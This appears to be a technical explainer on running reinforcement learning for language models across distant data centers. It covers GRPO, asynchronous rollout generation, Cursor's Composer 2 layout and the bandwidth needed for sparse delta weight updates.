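# Reinforcement learning spread across many data centers, and what it does to the advantage of one giant site

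## How reinforcement learning uses machines, and how pretraining differs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, a checker scores the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers apply RL after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. They first used RL to fit language models to human preferences, and more recently to make them better at mathematics, programming and using software tools.

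In ordinary pretraining, all the machines exchange large amounts of data at every step, so they need fast connections to one another. In RL, many of the machines only generate attempts and barely need to communicate, so a developer can put them at distant sites linked by the internet or by leased or private fiber. A dispersed run is a single training run whose machines are at several distant sites, whoever owns the machines.

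### One step of RL

The current version of the model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. On a math problem, the policy writes its reasoning and an answer in a single turn. On a programming task, a rollout may take many turns. The policy issues a command, a code sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the policy continues from there.

A step begins with the rollout workers, machines or groups of machines that each hold a copy of the policy. They generate several rollouts for every task in a batch, and a checker scores the rollouts. A group of machines called the learner uses the scores to update the weights. A weight sync then sends the new weights to the rollout workers, which start on the next batch.

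To turn scores into updates, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, describe it as the most widely adopted one in RL for language models. Older methods trained a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task. Its central quantity is the advantage of rollout *i*:

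$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rollout's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all $G$ rollouts for that task. The learner raises the probability of the rollout's text if the advantage is positive, meaning the rollout beat its group's average, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The full algorithm also limits how much one update gains from shifting these probabilities.

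Suppose a task gets 16 rollouts, and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only 1 is right, its advantage is about +3.9. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the scores do not differ, every advantage is zero, and the machines have learned nothing from that task. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

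Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts come out the same way, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's trade-offs. *OR Else* (2026) mentions that GRPO can also favor longer responses, which a later variant called Dr. GRPO corrects. Longer responses also use more machine time because there is more text to generate.

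DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with RL directly on a pretrained base, gives a sense of the scale of RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, or 512 rollouts, which comes to about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. A rollout could run to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and to 65,536 late in the run. A rule-based checker compared the final answer with the correct one, or compiled the code and ran test cases. It also checked the format, but it did not constrain the reasoning itself. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage before RL, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped it because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit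 what the model explores. Accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Waiting, or not waiting

In synchronous RL, the learner waits until every rollout in the step is complete, and the workers then wait for the new weights. *RollPacker* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement. It wastes a lot of machine time because rollouts differ so much in length. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that in some tasks the longest 1% of rollouts were at least ten times as long as the median. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a run on 64 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

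In asynchronous RL, the workers keep generating rollouts while the learner updates the policy. By the time the learner trains on a rollout, it has already updated the policy that generated it. The number of updates in between is the rollout's staleness. A little staleness is common even when generation and learning take turns. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and trained on them over 16 updates, so the last batch came from weights that were 15 updates old.

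Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compared 16 open-source RL libraries and found the same design in all of them: one pool of GPUs generates rollouts, another trains, and a buffer between them holds the finished rollouts. Hugging Face had picked libraries built for asynchronous training, which partly explains the agreement. Qin and colleagues, who work on a synchronous system, report that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training, because stale data can hurt the final model and makes a run harder to debug and reproduce. The asynchronous design suits a dispersed run because the GPUs keep working while new weights are in transit, so a slow link delays the run less.

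### How much of the time goes into generation

On reasoning tasks such as single-turn mathematics, Sheng and colleagues found that generation took up to 83.1% of total execution time in synchronous systems. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8 billion weights on a multi-turn task, fixing bugs from real software projects (the SWE-bench tasks). Generation took 81.8% of the time, even though it had 32 GPUs and the learner had only 8. The imbalance is bigger in the multi-turn case despite the similar percentages, because four times as many GPUs were busy for more than four times as long.

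Other measurements range widely. The lowest come from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026), which ran the policy with prompts and output lengths copied from a commercial service's traffic.

| Measured by | Workload | Generation's share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mathematics, 32-billion-weight model, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
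| He and colleagues | Programming, same size and limit | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2, a model of about a trillion weights | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that also reads images | 63% |
| *RollPacker* | Tasks that a second language model scores | 71% |
| Gholipour | Replayed service traffic, 32-billion-weight model | 49% |
| Gholipour | The same with long chains of reasoning | 58% |

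Length explains much of this. When He and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 tokens or more, generation took more than 95% of the time. The type of task also matters. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that generation took 85.4% of the time for a programming task and 11.7% for video understanding, which has long inputs and short outputs.

Most of the high figures come from people who build faster generation systems and have reason to pick workloads where generation is the bottleneck. In a synchronous run, the generation phase also includes all the idling described above, so "generation takes 85% of the time" does not mean that 85% of the useful computing is generation. In one of Qin and colleagues' tasks, waiting for a few very long groups of rollouts took up nearly half of the generation phase. Still, with long reasoning or many turns, generation takes most of the machine time in all these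 measurements.

Generation takes more machine time than its calculations alone would require because, for each new token, a chip must read the model's weights and its stored results for the text so far from memory, which takes longer than the calculation. A rollout's tokens must also be generated one after another, whereas the learner has the finished text and can process all the tokens together. In one multi-turn workload, Zhu and colleagues found that generating a token took about 80 times as long as processing an input token: processing the input covered 96.68% of the tokens in about a quarter of the time, and generating the other 3.32% took the rest.

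### Pretraining, where every site waits for every other

The usual way to spread pretraining over many machines is data parallelism. Each group of machines holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. From that share it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight indicating how to change it. The groups must average their gradients before any of them updates its copy. Otherwise the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with several poorly trained models.

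A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and its gradient at the same precision is just as big. If a pretraining run uses ordinary data parallelism across several sites, each site has to send and receive data on that scale at every step, and none can begin the next step until the slowest link has finished its transfer. This is why developers want pretraining machines close together, though researchers have devised variants that exchange gradients less often.

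RL also has a gradient exchange, but it happens inside the learner, and the rollout workers take no part in it. A rollout depends on the weights, the task, the random draws that pick each token, and any tool outputs, but not on other rollouts. Sixteen attempts at one problem could therefore run in sixteen cities, and GRPO would need only the finished texts and their scores. In each step, a distant worker receives at most one set of weights and sends back text, which is tiny by comparison.

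Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, ran RL this way on a model with 32 billion weights. Each worker queried a server to find which step still needed rollouts, downloaded the weights through relay servers, generated its rollouts and submitted them as a file. Workers could join or leave during the run without interrupting it. Ordinary data parallelism does not allow this, because the average is incomplete if a group is missing.

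A large policy does not fit on one chip, so a worker is often several chips that exchange data constantly while they generate output. Sheng and colleagues used 4 GPUs per worker for a 32-billion-weight model and 8 for a 72-billion-weight one. The chips in a worker have to stay together, so a developer can only move whole workers to another city.

Adding workers also does not speed up steps proportionally. When Zhu and colleagues went from 16 to 24 generating GPUs, 50% more, generation time fell by only 10.3%. The batch stayed the same size, so each GPU had fewer rollouts to generate, but a chip takes nearly as long to read the weights for a few rollouts as for many. They estimated that even with unlimited GPUs and one rollout per worker, generation would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for training. Distant machines therefore help much more when the developer has more rollouts to generate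 than when the aim is to finish a fixed batch sooner.

### Three claims, and who owns the machines

RL runs have become big enough for their location to matter. Sheng and colleagues cite xAI, which scaled an RL job to 200,000 GPUs. If a large part of such a run can happen elsewhere, three claims about the wider industry become plausible:

- The power available at any one site matters less, because a developer short of electricity in one place can generate rollouts in another.
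- One giant cluster is worth less, since much of the work does not use the fast internal network that sets it apart from the same number of chips in scattered buildings.
- Arguments that rest on concentrated compute weaken. Some proposals for governing AI assume that training happens in a few large places, which a government can find and inspect.

None of these follows from the share of generation alone. RL starts from a model that somebody has to pretrain first. The learner also has to run somewhere, and how large it must be relative to the rollout workers is a separate question.

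The claims also depend on whether the sites or their ownership is dispersed. A company that trains one model across five of its own campuses has dispersed only the sites. That is enough to ease a power shortage at any single campus, but it does much less to hide the run from a regulator, who can still ask the company about it. Dispersed ownership means that the machines belong to many parties, which can happen even within one building that rents space to several of them. Rented and borrowed capacity falls between the two. ByteDance's Seed team, according to Zhu and colleagues, runs rollout workers on cloud GPUs that the provider may take back at any time. ByteDance does not own those machines, but it has a contract with someone who does.

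INTELLECT-2 went furthest toward dispersed ownership. The run was permissionless, meaning that outsiders could join with their own machines without vetting. This created a problem that a company with five campuses does not have. A stranger could save compute by generating rollouts with a less demanding model or by cutting them short, so the organizers had to check for both. Strangers generated the rollouts, but the learner and the relay servers that distributed each new version of the policy ran on central machines that the organizers trusted.

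## Choosing which parts of a run can go to distant sites

A wide-area link, which connects distant sites, carries less data per second than the wiring inside a data center, and each message takes longer to arrive. A developer can buy more capacity, but most of the delay comes from distance and can't be removed. A round trip between New York and London takes roughly 70 milliseconds. A part of the run can therefore move to a distant site if the machines at both ends have other work to do while a message is in transit.

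The delays below are rough magnitudes for an asynchronous run that updates the policy every few minutes.

| Connection | What passes over it | How often | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the learner's chips | Gradients, weights, intermediate results | Many times per update | Well under a millisecond |
| Among the chips of one rollout worker | Intermediate results | At every layer, for every token | Well under a millisecond |
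| Learner to rollout workers | New weights | Once per update | Minutes |
| Rollout workers to learner | Finished rollouts | Once per rollout | Minutes |
| Rollout worker to task environment and back | Commands and their output | Once per turn | Up to a few seconds |
| To the scorer and back | Finished rollouts, scores | Once per rollout | Seconds to minutes |

### What the parts exchange

The learner's chips go through each update in lockstep and depend on data-center networking of hundreds of gigabits a second or more per chip, so developers normally keep them in one place.

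A rollout worker depends much less on the learner, because it can keep generating with old weights until new ones arrive. The main example is Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026. A weight update took 5 to 15 minutes, according to the engineers interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Workers usually send back little more than text, but some models require them to send more. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many blocks of weights called experts. A routing step picks a few experts for each token. Small rounding differences can make the learner pick different experts than the worker did and then update the wrong weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that, to prevent this, the workers record their choices and send them back for the learner to reuse.

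These records can be big. Composer 2's base model, Kimi K2.5, has 61 layers and picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. At two bytes per choice, this comes to about 1 kilobyte per token, compared with around 4 bytes for the text. Before compression, a rollout of 100,000 tokens would return about 100 megabytes, and a thousand rollouts would return about 100 gigabytes. This data can arrive late, but a planner who counts only the text will badly underestimate how much has to be sent.

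A task environment, such as the sandbox that runs a rollout's commands, needs ordinary processors (CPUs), not GPUs. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL system with separate clusters for environments, rollout workers and the learner. In its tests, an exchange between a worker and an environment carried at most 2.7 megabytes, and the transfer took 0.02 seconds on average and 1.4 seconds at most.

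The number of exchanges matters more than their size. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that ran Composer 2's rollout workers, told Sequoia Capital that a rollout might take about 50 turns, and a session 5 to 10 minutes or longer. If every turn crosses a link with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, distance adds 5 seconds, or less than 2% of the session. Cursor's Lee Robinson says in AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* that some rollouts make hundreds of tool calls. At the same round-trip time, 500 calls in sequence would add only 50 seconds, and the worker can generate text for other rollouts while it waits.

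Starting an environment is more of a problem because the host machine has to download an image, a file with the operating system, software and code the task needs. Gao and colleagues found that startup could take hundreds of seconds in production, mainly because simultaneous downloads saturated the network and the hosts ran short of processor time and disk capacity. So it makes sense to put environments next to a store of their images, even if that puts them farther from the GPUs.

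Scoring happens once per rollout. If a second language model does the scoring, its weights stay fixed during the run, so its site never needs a weight sync. If the scorer runs tests on edited code, it needs the environment's final state, and it is usually easier to run the tests where the environment is than to send the state elsewhere. Gao and colleagues sent up to 5.2 megabytes per scoring call, with an average delay of 0.01 seconds.

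GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, so the learner cannot use any of them until every rollout in the group has a score. If a developer spreads every group over all sites, one slow site delays every group. If each group stays at a single site, a slow site delays only the groups generated there.

### The smallest useful site

Since a rollout worker's chips have to stay together, a useful site must hold at least one complete copy of the policy.

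A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger, because 4-bit formats keep some weights at higher precision and store scaling factors. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives 594 gigabytes for the 4-bit version of a closely related model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, which leaves 534 gigabytes for working memory, mostly stored results for the text of each rollout in progress. At 8 bits, the weights would leave less than 100 gigabytes.

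The published instructions for running these models agree with this arithmetic. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* gives 16 GPUs as the smallest deployment at 8 bits, and the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives 8 H200s at 4 bits. Four of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, which each have more memory, are enough at 4 bits, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*.

A high-end consumer card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them to hold the roughly 640 gigabytes that the model requires in practice. (A PC with that much ordinary memory could hold the weights, but few consumers own one, and ordinary memory is many times slower than a GPU's.) If the 20 cards are in 20 homes, the model has to be split among them and run over the internet.

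One way is to split every layer over all the cards, as servers commonly do. The cards must then combine their results at least once per layer before the next layer can start. With 61 layers and 50 milliseconds per exchange, a token takes about 3 seconds, and a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes more than 8 hours. The other is to give each card a few consecutive layers, so a token's data crosses the network only once per card. This takes 1 second per token, or nearly 3 hours for the same rollout. The cards can stay busy by working on many rollouts at once, but each rollout still arrives hours late. The copy also stops if any card drops out. If each home is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are online only 82% of the time.

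Smaller models can fit on one consumer graphics card. A model with 32 billion weights, the size Jaghouar and colleagues trained in INTELLECT-2, takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which leaves some room on the card for working memory.

The smallest site that can run a trillion-weight model is less efficient than a larger one. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 on 128 H200s. With an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, LMSYS had spread the experts over 96 GPUs and separated input processing from output generation, and reported five times the throughput of the simpler method of splitting each layer. Communication between servers took a lot of time even inside a data center, so a deployment this large has to stay within one. Each site must also download the same amount of data at each weight sync, whether it runs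 one copy of the model or fifty. One server with eight GPUs is therefore a realistic minimum for a trillion-weight model at 4 bits, but a developer with a choice would probably prefer sites with dozens or hundreds.

### Matching each part to its hardware

Once the parts are separate, each can run on the chips that suit it. Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba tested this with two Nvidia GPUs, the H800 and the H20. The H800 does 6.7 times as many calculations per second as the H20 and costs about 2.85 times as much, but the H20 reads its memory slightly faster. For the same money, a developer gets more calculation from H800s and much more memory speed from H20s.

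*RollArt* compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took 53% to 98% as long as the H20s, depending on the batch size. Calculation matters more in such a game because the policy has to process a growing history. On mathematics problems with long reasoning and fewer than five turns, where memory speed matters more, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. The common recommendation to send all rollouts to cheap chips with fast memory is therefore wrong for tasks with many turns.

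A further test compared three rollout fleets of roughly equal cost. A mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s, with each task going to the chips that suit it, finished steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s.

Moving scoring to a shared pool that assigns GPUs only on demand also helped. The GPUs reserved for a scoring model had been busy about 6% of the time. After the move, utilization rose to 88%, and the rollout phase of a step fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Much of this speedup must come from freeing the four reserved GPUs to generate rollouts, which doubled the number of GPUs doing that work.

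With all its features enabled, *RollArt* completed training steps 2.05 times as fast as an improved synchronous system and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL, an asynchronous one. It ran on 96 H800s and 32 H20s, at about 83% of the hourly cost of the 128 H800s that the other systems used. However, the tests used the RollArt team's own reimplementations of the competing systems, and models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

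For a dispersed run, the bigger limitation is the network. The GPU clusters were connected by Ethernet at 200 gigabits a second, far more than most developers have between cities. Even so, syncing weights caused more delay than any other part of the separation. With the 32-billion-weight model, rollout workers would have lost 157 seconds per update waiting for the whole transfer. Generating rollouts during the transfer cut the wait to 9.6 seconds. *RollArt* is good evidence for giving each part different hardware, but it does not show that the same layout works across a continent.

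### Composer 2

Cursor's reinforcement learning run for Composer 2 spanned an ocean. The policy has 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for any one token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Cursor divided it into four services that could grow, shrink or fail separately: training, inference (the rollout workers), environments and evaluations.

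Federico Cassano, who led the research at Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that large contiguous clusters are hard to find, so Cursor found one big enough for the learner and put the rollout workers in smaller clusters elsewhere. He counted four clusters, but Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* quotes him saying "3 (sometimes 4)". The number may have varied because Cursor also borrowed GPUs from its commercial service, which ran the previous Composer model, when customers were using it least.

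Fireworks ran the rollout workers in the United States and Europe. After each update, the learner compressed the new weights and uploaded them to shared cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded them from there, so none needed a direct connection to the learner. The workers paused for about 30 seconds to swap in the new weights, which they could do in the middle of a rollout.

The environments ran on Anyrun, Cursor's platform for running untrusted code, which also serves its customers' coding agents. Each environment was a small virtual machine with a full development setup, including a browser. A global service received the learner's requests for environments and passed each to one of several Anyrun clusters. A cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of environments and start more than 500 a second. Anyrun used several types of processor because Cursor took whatever machines were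 available.

Some tools cannot run inside the sandbox. Semantic search, which finds code by its meaning, depends on Cursor's own servers, so Cursor kept a separate copy of its product's backend for training. Cursor also routed all internet traffic from the environments through a proxy that restricted what the policy could reach. Anyone who adds an environment site has to provide these services there or accept the delay of reaching them remotely.

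Cursor reports many partial or full outages of the inference and environment services during the run. None brought down the training job, which Cursor credits to the separation of the services. It gives no figure for the time lost, but when inference is completely down, the learner can only work through the rollouts it already has. When a machine in the training cluster failed, the system replaced it with standby machines that were already running. The report does not describe the loss of a whole region.

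Cursor also saved work in progress, because repeating a long programming rollout takes a lot of compute. It took memory snapshots of the environments, so after a crash it could restore a codebase and still score the attempt. It also stored completed groups of rollouts, each labeled with the version of the policy that generated it. After a restart, the scheduler could either load these groups or request new rollouts.

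Researchers disagree about how many of a run's GPUs can move this way. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs at Alibaba, Gao and colleagues used five GPUs for generation for every one in the learner. Cassano calls it a myth that RL needs far more computing for generation than for training. In theory, he argues, generation needs only a third as many GPUs as the learner, because training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating it. This assumes each GPU handles enough rollouts at once that calculation, not memory, limits its speed. By his reasoning, better inference software leaves a smaller share of the run that can move to distant sites.

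### How a layout fails

Slow environments can undo the benefit of fast GPUs. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to fix software bugs, and steps averaged 366 seconds when nothing went wrong. Generation took 54% of that time, the learner 23% and starting environments 15%. In production, environments timed out in about one in ten steps. Those steps averaged 513 seconds, and startup took up 78% of their rollout time. After the team set up caches close to the machines that run the environments, more than 99.99% of startups succeeded.

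A slow tool call delays a run much more if other rollouts have to wait for it. Some systems send a whole batch of commands to the environments and wait for every reply before generating the next turn. *RollArt* lets each rollout continue without waiting for the others. In a test with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds, this was 1.23 times as fast as batching when the delays were nearly uniform, and 2.27 times as fast when they varied widely.

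Handling rollouts separately does not shorten the long ones. In the Alibaba run, the longest response in each step was at least five times the average length, and the highest number of turns was more than 40 times the average. The longest step took an hour and a half. The learner's GPUs spent up to 62% of a step waiting for enough finished rollouts. One remedy is to start more rollouts than the learner needs and cancel the slowest, which sped up generation by up to 1.62 times. But if a distant site is slower than the rest, or handles the longest tasks, its rollouts will be canceled most often, and the policy will learn less from those tasks.

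Machines also become unavailable when they break down or their owner needs them for something else. When a rollout worker fails repeatedly, *RollArt* removes it and continues its rollouts on healthy workers. Moving a rollout takes fairly little work, since the new worker needs only the text so far and can recompute its working memory. The state of the environment, such as a half-edited codebase, is harder to replace, but it survives the loss of the worker if the environment runs at a different site.

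Apple designed its system for machines that higher-priority jobs can reclaim at any time. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips this way. A central controller regularly saves the weights, its position in the task list and the state of its random number generators. After an interruption, it reloads this record and issues the same tasks in the same order. Apple's run can therefore recover without whatever was in the machines' memory, whereas Cursor saves individual rollouts because its rollouts take so long to repeat.

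None of these systems has a second learner at another site, so if the learner's cluster fails, the policy stops improving until the learner restarts from its last saved weights. The remaining sites can go on generating rollouts for a while in the meantime. If a rollout cluster fails, the others continue with fewer machines.

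## Working out the bandwidth between sites

Distant rollout workers need new weights after every update, and for a large model this weight sync is usually the biggest regular transfer in the run. The time it spends on the link is a simple division:

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

Here $S$ is the number of bytes sent, $B$ is the link speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. The result has to be shorter than the time the run can wait.

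Fireworks AI gives example sizes for a frontier model. A full checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of all the weights, is 1,024 GiB. A delta update, which contains only the weights that changed since the last version, averages 20.3 GiB. (A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.)

| Transfer | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits | At 100 gigabits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 1,024 GiB | 2 hours 27 minutes | 14 minutes 40 seconds | 88 seconds |
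| Delta update, 20.3 GiB | 2 minutes 54 seconds | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

How long a sync can take depends on whether work stops during it. If work stops and a step otherwise takes 10 minutes, machines on a link of 10 gigabits a second work 41% of the time when the learner sends full checkpoints and 97% when it sends delta updates.

In asynchronous RL, the workers keep generating during the transfer, so the link only has to send each version of the weights before the learner finishes the next. If the learner finishes an update every 5 minutes, full checkpoints need at least 29 gigabits a second and delta updates about 0.6. On a slower link, the workers must skip versions or fall further behind, and too much staleness harms training.

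Sending weights directly to more sites also takes longer. A learner that sends full checkpoints to four sites over one 10-gigabit link needs almost an hour, compared with 70 seconds for delta updates. It can instead upload one copy to cloud storage or a relay, and the sites can fetch the weights from there.

A single connection also rarely gets the full speed of a long link. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports sending 202 megabytes from the United States to Canada over a link that varied between 0.5 and 1 gigabit a second. One connection took 4.71 seconds (0.34 gigabits a second), while several in parallel took 2.90 seconds (0.56 gigabits a second). It is safer to plan with a measured speed than with the contracted speed.

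### Why so few weights change

The learner changes nearly every weight in every update, but most of the changes are so small that they disappear when the weights are rounded for the rollout workers. The learner keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, while the workers usually generate with 16-bit copies in a format called BF16. This format has only 128 steps between one power of two and the next, or two to three significant digits.

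A worker stores a weight of 0.01 as 0.010010, the nearest BF16 number. The next BF16 number up is 0.010071. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL, one update moves the weight by about that amount, to 0.010003. This still rounds to 0.010010, so the worker's copy doesn't need to change and the learner sends nothing for this weight. The learner's 32-bit copy keeps the change. After 14 updates in the same direction, the weight is 0.010042, which rounds to 0.010071, and the next delta update includes it.

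Adam, the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that most language model developers use, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in each update. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so a large gradient does not cause a proportionally large change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that, in the version of Adam it analyzes, an update cannot exceed 10 times the learning rate with common default settings. With the settings that many language model developers prefer, the limit is 1.41 times the learning rate.

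A weight stored in BF16 usually stays the same after an update smaller than about 1/256 of its value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that applies to weights larger than about 0.0008. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, between 95% and 98% of the weights were above this size. An even higher share of the weights, around 99%, stayed the same, partly because successive updates often push a weight in opposite directions.

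Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, extended the measurements to much larger models, including mixture-of-experts models.

| Measured by | Model | Weights that changed in one update |
|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion weights | 1.0% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.7% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.8% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.0% |
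| Ruan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 1% to 2% |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 0.5% or less after the first few updates |

The choice of RL algorithm makes little difference to the share. On the 30-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues tried three algorithms, asynchronous training and multi-turn tasks, and the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.7%.

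A worker that skips a few versions does not need a much bigger delta update. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of the weights differed between versions eight updates apart, and fewer than 3% between versions 32 updates apart. Many of the changes are to the same weights. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, by the tenth sync, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier sync.

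The changes are spread thinly over the whole model, so a developer saves bandwidth mainly by skipping individual weights that stayed the same rather than whole blocks. Ruan and colleagues expect very large mixture-of-experts models to need even smaller updates, reasoning that only the experts the model used receive changes. They did not have the GPUs to test this, and the measurements in *SparseRL-Sync* are evidence against it, since 98% of the expert blocks in the 30-billion-weight model changed in every one of ten consecutive syncs.

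### What would make delta updates bigger

The number format has the largest measured effect. In one run, Hu and colleagues counted how many weights appeared to change in each format. In 32-bit numbers, 99.5% did, so a delta update would be useless. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, 2.4% did, four times the 0.6% in BF16. In FP8, an 8-bit format, less than 0.1% did. A developer who switches the rollout workers from BF16 to FP16 for more precise results therefore has to plan for bigger updates.

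Higher learning rates also push more weights over the rounding threshold. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that RL developers can't raise them much anyway, because training became unstable above about 0.000005 in their experiments, which used GRPO on models of up to 7 billion weights. Similar runs may face the same limit, but a method that stays stable at higher learning rates would need more bandwidth. Pretraining uses learning rates 100 to 1,000 times as high, so the same trick does not carry over to it.

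The bandwidth estimate also assumes that training uses the Adam optimizer. Plain gradient descent does not limit the size of each weight change, so a spike in the gradients could alter many weights at once. Miahi and Belilovsky did not test plain gradient descent, and they warn that their results may not hold for Muon, a newer alternative to Adam.

The updates also grow if learners at several sites train separately and combine their results only occasionally. When Miahi and Belilovsky tried this with a method called PULSELoCo, between 4% and 6% of the weights changed from one shared version to the next.

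### From changed weights to bytes

If 1% of the weights change, the delta update is not 100 times smaller than the checkpoint, because the learner must also send the position of every changed weight. For a model with $N$ weights, of which a share $\rho$ changed, the size is

$$S_{\text{delta}} = \rho N (b_v + b_i)$$

where $b_v$ is the number of bytes per value and $b_i$ the number per position. A BF16 value takes 2 bytes and a plain position takes 4. With a trillion weights and 1% of them changed, this comes to 60 gigabytes, against 2,000 for all the weights in BF16. The saving is a factor of 33. If a third of the weights changed, the delta update would be as big as the checkpoint.

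Better encoding brings the factor back up. Since the positions are in order, the learner can send the gaps between them, which are much smaller numbers. Hu and colleagues store most gaps in 2 bytes and compress the values to 60–70% of their original size. At 60%, each changed weight takes 3.2 bytes, and with 0.62% of the weights changed, the update is 100 times smaller than the full set. Ruan and colleagues use a single byte for any gap below 128, which cut their updates from 414 to 202 megabytes.

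### The steps of a delta update

The systems differ in detail, but most follow the same sequence.

1. The learner publishes a base checkpoint with all the weights, and every worker downloads it once. It repeats this at intervals so that new workers can catch up. Miahi and Belilovsky did so every 50 updates.
2. After an update, the learner extracts the changes. It rounds the new weights to the workers' format, compares them with the previous version, and stores the position and new value of each one that differs.
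3. The learner compresses the file, labels it with a version number, adds a checksum (a short code calculated from the data), and uploads it to cloud storage or to relays near the workers.
4. The workers download and unpack the file while they continue to generate rollouts.
5. Each worker applies the changes and compares the checksum with its own. If they differ, it discards the result and starts again from a base checkpoint.
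6. The worker swaps in the new version, either between batches or, as in Composer 2, in the middle of a rollout.

Miahi and Belilovsky send new weight values rather than differences, because rounding errors would build up over repeated additions. The worker ends up with exactly the weights it would have received in a full transfer, so the compression itself cannot harm learning. Hu and colleagues checked this over 500 training steps and found that every weight matched after every sync. The average reward was 0.738 with both compressed and full transfers.

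The division at the start omits the time needed for extraction and installation. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed the whole process for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, with cloud storage between the learner and the workers. The total is the sum of separate measurements of the local work and the storage transfers. The table shows one of the paper's four workloads; the fixed part is what remains after subtracting the time that varies with link speed.

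| Method | Fixed part | Total at 10 gigabits a second | Total at 1 gigabit | Total at 0.1 gigabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 229 seconds | 314 seconds | 18 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| PULSE, Miahi and Belilovsky's delta method | 95 seconds | 99 seconds | 141 seconds | 9 minutes |
| AReaL-DTE | 26 seconds | 31 seconds | 71 seconds | 8 minutes |

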